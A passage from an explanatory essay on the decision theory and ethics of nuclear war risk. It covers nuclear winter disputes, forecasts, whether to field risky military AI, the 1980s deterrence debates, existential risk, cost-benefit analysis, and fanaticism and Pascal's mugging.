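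Scientists dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated fires from a war with 100 small nuclear weapons and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause lasting global cooling. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers objected that the simulated area was a suburb with little to burn and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes of fire. In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere depended heavily on how much fuel the target area contained.

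Evidence from real fires is inconclusive. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 mostly stayed low, but smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose into the stratosphere and remained there for months. Neither event resembles hundreds of burning cities. Even if soot had no effect, the largest war in the table would kill 360 million people directly, and others would die as hospitals, transport and power failed. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain.

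All three wars would kill far more than 10 million people, the survey's threshold for a catastrophe, so its forecasts cannot be used to tell which of them to expect. Multiplying the experts' 5% by 5.3 billion deaths would treat every catastrophe as the worst case. Calculating expected deaths requires a separate probability for each size of war.

### Why a very large war need not end humanity

A war could destroy billions of years of healthy life without killing everyone, but news reports sometimes treat nuclear war and human extinction as the same thing. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) describes a study in which a Lancet commission of 37 experts ranked nuclear war and malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health. But the commission compared the threats by years of healthy life lost.

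Scouras calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk but rejects the claim that it is an existential one. Even in the worst case Xia and colleagues modeled, about a billion people survive. Crop losses would vary by region, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the likely targets and export a lot of food, would have a better chance of feeding their populations. Humanity would go extinct only if something killed the survivors in every such place or stopped them from having children who survive.

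Participants in the 2022 tournament made separate forecasts for nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing at least 10% of humanity, and for human extinction. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, superforecasters gave a median 4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons. The experts' medians were 8% and 0.55%. The ratios of these medians suggest that about 1 in 54 such catastrophes would end in extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and about 1 in 15 by the experts'. Much of the disagreement about extinction came from uncertainty about nuclear winter.

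## Expected value and the choice between arming and holding back

If a government fields a risky AI system, a malfunction may start a war, but if it holds back, a better-armed rival may attack. A utilitarian would choose the option with fewer expected deaths, which requires estimating the probability and death toll of each kind of war.

### The calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the yearly risks:

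| Choice | War through enemy attack | War through accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field the system | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Hold back | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Fielding the system deters some attacks but causes more accidents, and the total annual risk of war is 0.9% either way. If any such war would kill 10 million people, each choice leads to 90,000 expected deaths a year (0.009 × 10 million). An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the accident risk would then change which choice is better. If the accident risk from fielding is 0.5% rather than 0.4%, expected deaths from fielding rise to 100,000 a year and the government should hold back. If it is 0.3%, they fall to 80,000 and the government should field the system. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely. In the largest survey of nuclear forecasts, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.25% and the median superforecaster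 put it at 0.05%, a gap twice as large as that error.

Fielding lowers the annual risk of attack by 0.3 percentage points and raises the annual risk of accidental war by the same amount, so with these figures the choice depends only on which kind of war would kill more people. If an attack would kill 10 million and an accidental war 5 million, the expected death toll is 70,000 a year with fielding and 85,000 with holding back. An accidental war might well be smaller, because leaders who realise that nobody meant to start it have a reason to stop, but it might be larger if it began while both sides' forces were on high alert.

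The estimated risk of fielding also has to include the rival's response. Based on the race models, the rival might field a similar system, which could also malfunction. If that system added 0.2 percentage points of accident risk, the total risk from fielding would rise to 1.1%.

A government can often delay fielding instead of making a permanent choice. In the original example, waiting a year adds no expected deaths, because holding back is no more dangerous than fielding. If a year of testing would cut the accident risk from 0.4% to 0.2%, testing first would prevent 20,000 expected deaths in each later year. The case for more testing grows stronger as the expected deaths from the two options get closer.

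One year's events can change the next year's risk. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* compares the danger of nuclear war to loaded dice, because one throw can alter the odds on the next. A frightening accident might lead two governments to agree on safeguards, or to put their forces on permanent alert.

### Whose deaths count

A government may count only its own citizens' deaths, but utilitarianism counts everyone's equally. Suppose that an enemy attack would kill 6 million people at home and 2 million abroad. An accidental war, which begins when the country's own system strikes its rival, would kill 3 million at home and 9 million abroad. With the same probabilities as before, these are the expected deaths each year:

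| Choice | At home | Abroad | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field the system | 42,000 | 46,000 | 88,000 |
| Hold back | 51,000 | 25,000 | 76,000 |

Governments that agree on every fact can still disagree about whether to field the system, because they may value foreign lives differently. Each year, fielding it is expected to save 9,000 citizens and kill 21,000 foreigners. A government that values all lives equally should therefore hold back, and fielding is the better choice only for one that values a citizen's life more than about 2.3 times as much as a foreigner's, including one that counts only its own citizens.

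Governments usually claim a special duty to their own people. Goodin, in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, accepts this duty but sees it as a practical way of dividing up a duty that everyone owes to everyone, because people are better off when each person has a particular state to protect them. On this view, the special duty cannot override the general duty it comes from, so it would be hard to justify saving 9,000 citizens if doing so led to the deaths of 21,000 foreigners.

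During the Cold War, people often asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under Soviet domination or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, objects that the question is too narrow even when asked about a whole country, because it leaves out people in enemy and neutral countries. An American defeat might change little for them, while a nuclear war could kill them.

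### Lackey's case for unilateral disarmament

In the 1980s, philosophers used this kind of reasoning to debate whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Douglas Lackey argued that it should in a 1982 article, *Missiles and Morals*. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, summarises the argument:

- If the United States keeps its weapons, the most likely nuclear war is two-sided.
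- If it disarms, the most likely nuclear war is a one-sided Soviet attack, which would kill no more than a fifteenth as many people.
- Deterrence therefore saves lives only if it makes nuclear war more than 15 times less likely than disarmament would.
- Deterrence probably does not reduce the risk that much, so a utilitarian should reject it.

Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war would kill 150 million. If disarmament carried a 30% chance of attack over some period, the expected death toll would be 3 million. Deterrence would have a lower expected toll only if it kept the chance of war below 2% over the same period.

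The argument does not need an exact estimate of either risk. On Lackey's figures, someone who is confident that deterrence makes war between 2 and 10 times less likely should favour disarmament, even without knowing the exact factor. But many defenders of deterrence thought that a Soviet attack on a disarmed West was nearly certain. If an attack were certain, deterrence would save lives as long as it kept the risk of war below about one in 15.

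Counting only deaths also leaves out what a nuclear-armed rival could demand without fighting. McMahan's version of the argument includes this danger, and favours disarmament if it lowers the chance of nuclear war without raising the chance of Soviet domination by significantly more. McMahan argues that nuclear war would be worse than domination for people who would rather live under domination than die. Even for those who would rather die, domination need not be worse than war, because they could still choose death. The argument is weaker if deterrence is already very safe. If the chance of nuclear war is only 1%, disarmament can reduce it by at most one percentage point, but could raise the chance of domination by much more. McMahan concludes only that disarmament is better than the existing policy. A small arsenal meant solely to deter nuclear attack might be better than either.

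Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka replied to Lackey in the same journal in 1983. The title of Hardin's reply, *Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament*, names an option missing from Lackey's comparison. If both superpowers disarmed, neither could launch a sudden nuclear attack on the other. But mutual disarmament is difficult to achieve because, as Goodin observes, citing Hardin, each country will hold out in the hope of being the only one left with nuclear weapons.

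Kavka had argued in an earlier paper that expected value was the wrong rule for this decision and that a utilitarian could accept deterrence. He replied to Lackey in *Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament*, and Lackey answered both critics that July in *Disarmament Revisited*. Two years later, Lackey repeated the fifteen-to-one comparison and referred readers worried about nuclear blackmail to the fuller calculations in his 1982 article and a later book.

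Disarming could itself be dangerous. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, warns that nuclear states cannot reliably promise not to rearm during a conflict, so a failed attempt at disarmament could make a catastrophic war more likely. Rendall therefore recommends that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads each instead of abolishing them. Nelson expresses the problem in a formula. Disarmament is better if:

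λ(armed) > λ(disarmed) + w × Λ₀

Here the two λs are the rates of nuclear catastrophe with and without nuclear weapons, Λ₀ is the chance of a catastrophe during the transition, and w is the weight given to that chance. Suppose disarmament would cut the yearly risk from 0.9% to 0.5%, but the transition carries a one-time risk of 4%. A planner who spreads this risk over ten years would set w at 0.1. The right side is then 0.5% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.9%, so disarmament only breaks even. Over a longer period, disarmament would reduce the overall risk.

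### Choosing when the probabilities are unreliable

Experts have badly misjudged the risk of disaster in complex systems. Copp recalls in *Introduction: Deterrence and Disarmament* that a Ukrainian minister put the chance of a reactor meltdown at one in 10,000 years, in remarks published two months before the Chernobyl accident. Estimates of the chance of losing an American space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Nuclear near misses could be evidence either that safeguards and calm judgment work or, as Weiner (2023) discusses, that the world has been lucky.

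Kavka described the choice about deterrence as one between a smaller risk of a graver disaster (nuclear war) and a greater risk of a lesser disaster (domination by the rival). He proposed that when the probabilities in such a choice are unreliable, one should choose the option least likely to end in any disaster. He rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

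Suppose that deterrence carries a 2% chance of nuclear war, and that disarmament carries a 20% chance of domination but no chance of nuclear war. The rules then give different answers:

| Rule | What a government must know | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, if war is 20 times as bad as domination | Both probabilities and how bad each disaster is | Disarm |
| Expected value, if war is 5 times as bad | The same | Keep the weapons |
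| Maximin | Which disaster is worse | Disarm |
| Kavka's rule | Which disaster is more likely | Keep the weapons |

Kavka's rule only requires judging which of two disasters is more likely, which people can often do when they cannot say how likely either is. But it ignores how much worse one disaster may be than the other, so it would still favour keeping the weapons if the chance of nuclear war were 19% instead of 2%. The rule is therefore most plausible when the two disasters are similarly bad. It also gives no answer in the original fielding example, where both choices carry a 0.9% chance of war.

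In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, Goodin doubts that anyone can even rank the risks. The record without nuclear war is too short to judge from, and theories of how wars start disagree about whether a new weapon raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war. Expert judgment is no substitute, because people are poor at estimating probabilities and too confident in their estimates. Goodin concludes that deterrence means "playing the odds without knowing the odds", which is reckless when millions of lives are at stake.

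Goodin argues that governments should instead ask what each policy makes possible or impossible. If they cannot tell how one policy changes the probability of a disaster but know that another would rule it out, they should choose the second. Goodin thinks all-out nuclear war would be impossible if one superpower gave up its nuclear weapons and kept only defensive conventional forces, because the other superpower would have no reason to destroy a country that could not threaten it.

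Lackey objected that by this logic people should remove every potentially lethal object from their homes so that they could never commit murder. Goodin replied that long experience gives us reliable odds of a kitchen knife being used to kill, but not of nuclear weapons being used. The historian Marc Trachtenberg raised an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that if war had broken out around 1950, the United States would almost certainly have dropped every atomic bomb it had on the Soviet Union, which could hardly have struck back. Goodin answered that American leaders considered this only if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, which a country with purely defensive forces could not do.

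That answer depends on predicting how leaders would behave, which is the kind of judgment Goodin distrusts elsewhere. It also assumes that the remaining superpower's leaders are neither irrational nor genocidal, and that no third country has a comparable arsenal. Goodin accepts that if more countries had such arsenals, all but one would have to disarm. The assumption of only two superpowers is harder to defend now than in the 1980s, because nine states have nuclear weapons and China's arsenal is growing.

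Lackey responded differently to the lack of good data. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a 1986 review, he wrote that he would rather argue at length that his opponents' estimates were false than say that nobody knew the probabilities. This approach has a practical advantage, since a government has to choose a policy, and even keeping the current one means making a judgment about the probabilities.

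### Threats that would be wrong to carry out

Other critics of deterrence thought that it was wrong whatever the odds. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, gives a simple version of their argument:

- Deterrence requires an intention to retaliate after a nuclear attack.
- Retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people.
- It is wrong to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do.
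- Deterrence is therefore wrong.

A defender has to reject at least one premise. The defender could say the government is only bluffing, but a bluff would be hard to keep secret in an open society. The defender could also say retaliation is justified, but by then there may be little left to defend. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka instead rejects the premise about intentions. Unlike a murderer, who forms an intention in order to carry it out, a government intends to retaliate so that it will never have to. The intention can also save lives by changing what the rival does. Kavka thinks forming it can be right if it is probably the only way to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, is very likely to work, and has a strong utilitarian case in its favour.

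An armed robber also hopes he won't have to shoot, yet his threat is plainly wrong. Kavka answers that the robber is not preventing any injustice. If the victim had stolen the money from the gunman, who needed it for an operation to save his child's life, the threat would no longer be so clearly wrong.

Kavka accepts the strange consequence that a good and rational leader might have to become a worse person to do the right thing, which on this view is to intend to retaliate if attacked. Such a leader would know that there would be decisive reasons not to retaliate once an attack had happened, and so could not sincerely intend to do it.

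Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, asks whether a threat is wrong if carrying it out would be wrong. According to Kavka, Dworkin compares two imaginary defences that each deflect half of all incoming missiles. One can only send the missiles back to their launch sites, and the other sends them to enemy cities. Dworkin would permit the first but not the second, even if both would kill equally many civilians, because only the second uses the danger to civilians to deter an attack. Kavka replies that people may sometimes shift a danger onto others. For example, someone in a room with dynamite about to explode may throw it out of the window, even though it could injure a passer-by.

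Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, accepts that some uses of nuclear weapons could be legitimate, such as depth charges against submarines, but he condemns the deterrent because it requires everyone in the chain of command to be willing to massacre civilians if ordered to. Lackey, reviewing the book, observes that this makes the probability of a massacre irrelevant. On Kenny's view, each person should refuse to be a murderer, even if more murders result. Lackey says he cannot refute this view, but that Kenny never defends it. Hardin (1986), in *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, thinks nuclear weapons make outcomes matter more than the type of action, because the outcomes could be so terrible.

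Lackey tests the objection with a machine that would automatically retaliate against a nuclear attack. Suppose that building it is the only way to cut the chance of an attack from 90% to 10%, and that retaliation would not add greatly to the number of deaths. Many people would think it permissible to build the machine, although the retaliation itself would be wrong. Even if an attack would kill 50 million people and the retaliation another 50 million, the machine would reduce expected deaths from 45 million to 10 million. But this result depends on the large drop in risk. If the machine cut the chance of attack only from 2% to 1%, expected deaths would not change, because each attack would kill twice as many people.

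Some defenders of deterrence also disliked attempts at compromise. In 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States tolerated the possession of nuclear weapons, at least for a time, while condemning virtually any use of them. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Quinlan (1987), a British civil servant who supported deterrence, called this position flawed in both practice and logic.

Newer weapons complicate the objection because some would kill fewer bystanders. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, contrasts an early submarine missile with modern bombs. The missile was so inaccurate that it could have killed many thousands of civilians near its target, while the bombs are far more precise and can have a much smaller yield. However, leaders may be more willing to use a weapon that does less collateral damage.

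In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey makes a non-utilitarian objection to nuclear deterrence that does not depend on anyone's intentions. The five countries then practising deterrence had 33% of the world's population, and they imposed the risk of nuclear war on everyone else. Drivers endanger one another roughly equally, but countries without nuclear weapons cannot impose a similar risk on those that have them. Lackey also calculates that if a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, American drivers, who kill about 20,000 people a year in his example, would take 10,000 years to kill as many. He doubts that deterrence could last that long without a catastrophe. This comparison depends on the probability of nuclear war, since a low enough risk would make deterrence less deadly than driving.

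### Precaution and military AI

In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas to make a precautionary argument about autonomous weapons. Jonas argued in 1979 that modern technology threatened humanity's survival and that people should be guided by the dangers they could foresee. He thought it easier to protect humanity by identifying evils to avoid than by agreeing on goods to pursue. Kritski and Almeida argue that the fear of machines selecting and attacking targets without meaningful human control is a useful warning because it can build public support for limits before the risks become irreversible. They note that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped win support for arms control, and that pressure from scientists and others led to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

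The comparison between military AI and nuclear weapons is imperfect because AI capabilities are harder to measure, change very quickly, and are closely tied to economic competition.

The cautious choice is clear when only one option is dangerous, but a government choosing alone whether to field an AI system may face danger either way. It could hold back because it worries most about accidents, or field the system because it worries most about attack, and describe either choice as cautious. Kritski and Almeida acknowledge that Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage.

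Their proposals avoid much of this problem because they call for shared rules rather than restraint by one side. In the original example, holding back raised the risk of attack to 0.8% because the rival might exploit its advantage. If both countries held back, the risk of attack might stay at 0.5% and the risk of accident at 0.1%, for a total of 0.6% instead of 0.9%. With 10 million deaths in each war, that would save 30,000 lives a year in expectation, provided each country could tell whether the other was following the rules.

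## Very small chances of human extinction

Estimates of the harm a war would do usually count only people alive when it begins. Some utilitarians also count everyone who would have lived afterwards. They consider human extinction far worse than a war that kills billions but leaves survivors, because extinction would prevent all of those future lives.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes:

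- Peace.
- A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
- A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit thought most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were compressed into a day, everything up to now would take less than a second.

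Classical utilitarians would agree with him because extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness that people could ever have. Others who care little about total happiness might also agree, because they value science, art and moral progress and expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

Bostrom (2013) quantified the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. A war that killed 99% of the 8 billion people alive today would end about 7.9 billion lives. If it also killed the remaining 80 million, it would prevent those 10¹⁶ future lives, a loss more than a million times as large, provided that the survivors would otherwise have recovered.

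Even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction then has enormous expected value. Lowering it by a millionth of a percentage point saves 0.00000001 × 10¹⁶, or 100 million lives. Bostrom also considers a future in which computers run human minds, with room for 10⁵² lives. If that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (The article gives the equivalent of 10²⁰, which seems to be a slip.)

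From this, Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

The argument assumes that a life has the same value no matter when it is lived, and that creating a happy life is as good as preserving an equally happy one. Many people reject this, and think that failing to create someone harms nobody. Utilitarians who want the highest average well-being rather than the highest total need not accept it either. Parfit rejected the average view because it makes the value of having a child today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

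### The chance that a war causes extinction

A high chance of war does not by itself mean a high chance of extinction. The expected number of future lives lost is:

chance of war × chance that the war causes extinction × number of future lives

Suppose there is a 4% chance of a catastrophic nuclear war this century, and a 2% chance that such a war would cause human extinction. If it doesn't cause extinction, the war kills 2 billion of the 8 billion people alive. The table uses Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

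| | Chance of war | Chance that war causes extinction | Expected deaths among people alive | Expected future lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 2% | 85 million | 8 trillion |
| War becomes half as likely | 2% | 2% | 42 million | 4 trillion |
| Extinction after a war becomes half as likely | 4% | 1% | 82 million | 4 trillion |
| War becomes half as likely, but extinction after it three times as likely | 2% | 6% | 47 million | 12 trillion |

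For someone who counts future lives, halving the chance that a war leads to extinction is worth almost as much as halving the chance of war, although it barely helps people alive today. Storing food in places that are likely to escape attack might be one way to make extinction less likely. The last row could describe larger arsenals that deter more wars but make any war that still happens worse. In expectation, that change saves 38 million people alive today but results in 4 trillion fewer future lives.

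The 2% in this example is close to some published estimates. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century and about a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. These estimates imply one existential catastrophe for every 50 such wars, which is close to the ratio implied by the superforecasters' medians. The experts' medians imply about one extinction for every 15 nuclear catastrophes. Using that ratio instead of 2% would more than triple the expected loss of future lives, even if the chance of war stayed the same.

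### How continuing risk shrinks the stakes

Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives depends on humanity lasting for a billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, argues that people who think extinction is likely this century cannot easily assume that humanity will last so long. If the risk stays high and humanity survives the present danger, something else will probably destroy it soon afterwards.

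Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a programme reduces this century's risk by a fraction, f, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which includes this century and the expected future after it. The programme is therefore worth:

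f × r × v/r = f × v

The programme's value does not depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk gives it more danger to remove but also shortens the future it protects. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

This greatly reduces the result of Bostrom's original calculation, in which cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives. With a billion people each living for a century, v is a billion lives, so the same cut saves 10,000 lives if the continuing risk is 0.1% per century and 50 if it is 20%.

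Future centuries may be more valuable than this one if more people live in them or if people live better. But this adds much less to the value of reducing risk when the risk is high. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000 present centuries when the continuing risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%.

The best reply is that humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils.

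| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value becomes enormous only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

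Carl Shulman expects the danger to last only a few centuries. One of his reasons, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, is that wealth and technology will protect civilisation from natural disasters. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, people value extra consumption less as they get richer, so they spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that new technology causes more of the risk than consumption does, and that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a device that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth might also deflect one towards it.

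These doubts reduce the expected value of preventing extinction less than they seem to. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, the 10% cut would be worth about 16,000 centuries. Even a 1% chance of that adds about 160 centuries to the expected value. Thorstad's argument therefore works best for someone nearly certain that the risk will never fall that far, because for anyone less certain, most of the value comes from a future they consider unlikely.

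### Cost-benefit analysis without distant generations

A government may not need to settle any of this. Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future lives goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley instead use the method that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

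They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation has four steps:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
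- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- Agencies base the value of an expected life saved on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting that amount by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test even without counting future generations. Lives saved in other countries would be a further benefit.

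The 0.1-point reduction is the least secure part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar and think 0.5 points more likely, but they do not derive it from evidence about each measure. Under their other assumptions, the programme would cost more than its benefits are worth if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

The case for its nuclear measures is stronger, because they are cheap. These include keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, and taking American land-based missiles off launch-on-warning alert. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost no more than $10 billion over the decade. By the same arithmetic, they would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a war that kills 5 billion people by about 0.0015 percentage points. If the chance of such a war is 5% per century, or roughly 0.5% per decade, that is only about 1/300 of the risk. The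 measures would have to reduce the risk by more if the war killed fewer people, or if they weakened deterrence, a harm that a budget does not include. Experts also disagree about how well such measures work.

This approach leaves out some things that matter to people who care about the distant future. A refuge that would help a few survivors rebuild civilisation does little for most people alive today, so it might fail the test. Shulman and Thornley say governments should pay for such projects only as much as present citizens are willing to.

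### Pascal's mugging and the case for fanaticism

The argument from future lives multiplies a small probability by an enormous number, a method that can lead to absurd choices. In 2009 Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Suppose Pascal values the wallet as much as one happy day and thinks the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is one in a trillion. If the mugger promises more than a trillion happy days, Pascal maximises expected value by handing over the wallet. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can offset this by promising a larger reward.

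Most philosophers take such cases as a reason to reject fanaticism, the view that a large enough benefit is worth pursuing however unlikely it is. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting this view is worse than accepting it. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or pay for research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong but distrusts this intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

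The central argument for fanaticism uses a series of small trades. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in return for a slightly lower chance of getting them, and then repeats the offer.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
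|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept at least one of three unattractive claims:

- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness: the last ticket is better than the first, and the same holds however small the final chance becomes.
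- **Timidity**: at some point, no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a slight drop in the chance of getting it.
- **Intransitivity**: each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first.

If timidity is false, a big enough reward can always make the next trade an improvement. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket in a chain of such trades is better than the first. This proof does not depend on expected value, so abandoning expected value does not remove the problem.

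Wilkinson objects to Timidity, which may look like the easiest claim to accept. Suppose, for instance, that the value of extra happy lives had an upper limit, so that a reward already close to the limit would not be worth risking for a larger one. The good done by saving lives would then depend on how close the world already was to the limit, so Wilkinson argues that people would need to study ancient Egypt before they could choose between two risky ways of saving lives today. Parfit raised a similar objection to caring about average well-being.

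Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. A fanatical government might therefore fail to prevent a likely war while pursuing a remote possibility of eternal bliss. Beckstead and Thomas find both fanaticism and timidity implausible, and do not claim to have solved the paradox.

### Ignoring small probabilities

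Bradley Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who can make the same bet many times, because the wins and losses average out. But people live only once, and they will almost certainly never win a bet with a one in a trillion chance of success.

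Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a vast number of people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

A more technical problem is that the size of a probability depends on how finely someone describes the outcome. A 1% chance of nuclear war covers many possible wars with different dates, targets and weather. If someone describes these wars in enough detail, the probability of each falls below any threshold, and a person who ignored them one by one would ignore the whole 1%. Beckstead and Thomas describe a solution they call tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to both ends of the ranking. If each end covers one chance in 10,000, a 1% risk of war still counts, however finely anyone divides it.

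The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who ignore small probabilities can also lose money through a series of trades that each seem sensible. Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in a million and holds a ticket in a two-stage lottery. The ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the second stage, where it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving a billion lives. The combined chance is one in two million, so the holder treats the ticket as worthless and pays a small fee to swap it for one that is certain to save one life if it reaches the second stage. If it does, the first ticket's chance of success has risen to 1 in 2,000, which is too high for them to ignore, so they pay again to swap back. They would have been better off keeping the first ticket, whether or not they reached the second stage.

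Small risks also add up. Suppose a safety device on a single warhead has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a disastrous accident. An official with the same threshold who considered 10,000 warheads one at a time would refuse to fit the device to any of them. But fitting it to all 10,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, which the official would not ignore. The decision should not depend on whether the official considers the warheads separately or together.

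### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious person give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, a separate function, r(p), turns probabilities into weights. A chance p of a reward worth u, with nothing otherwise, is worth r(p) × u.

Suppose a cautious person weights probabilities by the function r(p) = p². A 50% chance of saving 100 people has a weight of 0.25, so it is only as good as saving 25 people for certain. A one in a million chance has a weight of one in a trillion. The mugger would have to promise a trillion times the value of the wallet instead of a million times, but a large enough promise would still work. Risk-weighting avoids fanaticism only if the value of rewards has a limit, or if the function gives very small probabilities no weight at all. The first is a form of timidity, and the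 second brings back many of the problems of ignoring small probabilities.

Caution instead increases the weight given to a small chance of disaster. If extinction is the worst possible outcome and has a probability of 1%, the same person gives it a weight of 1 − 0.99², or nearly 2%. A cautious person should therefore care more about preventing extinction than someone who maximises expected value. This would change if some futures were worse than extinction, such as one in which most people suffered terribly, because the extra weight would then go first to avoiding those futures.

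### Whether nuclear risk is small enough for the puzzle

The published estimates of nuclear risk are far from the probabilities in these thought experiments. The table starts from the superforecasters' medians and adds two invented steps.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 1 in 25 |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | About 1 in 1,350 |
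| A policy that removes 1% of the extinction risk prevents extinction | About 1 in 135,000 |
| An official with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting that policy adopted prevents extinction | About 1 in 135 million |
| The devil's last ticket pays out | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

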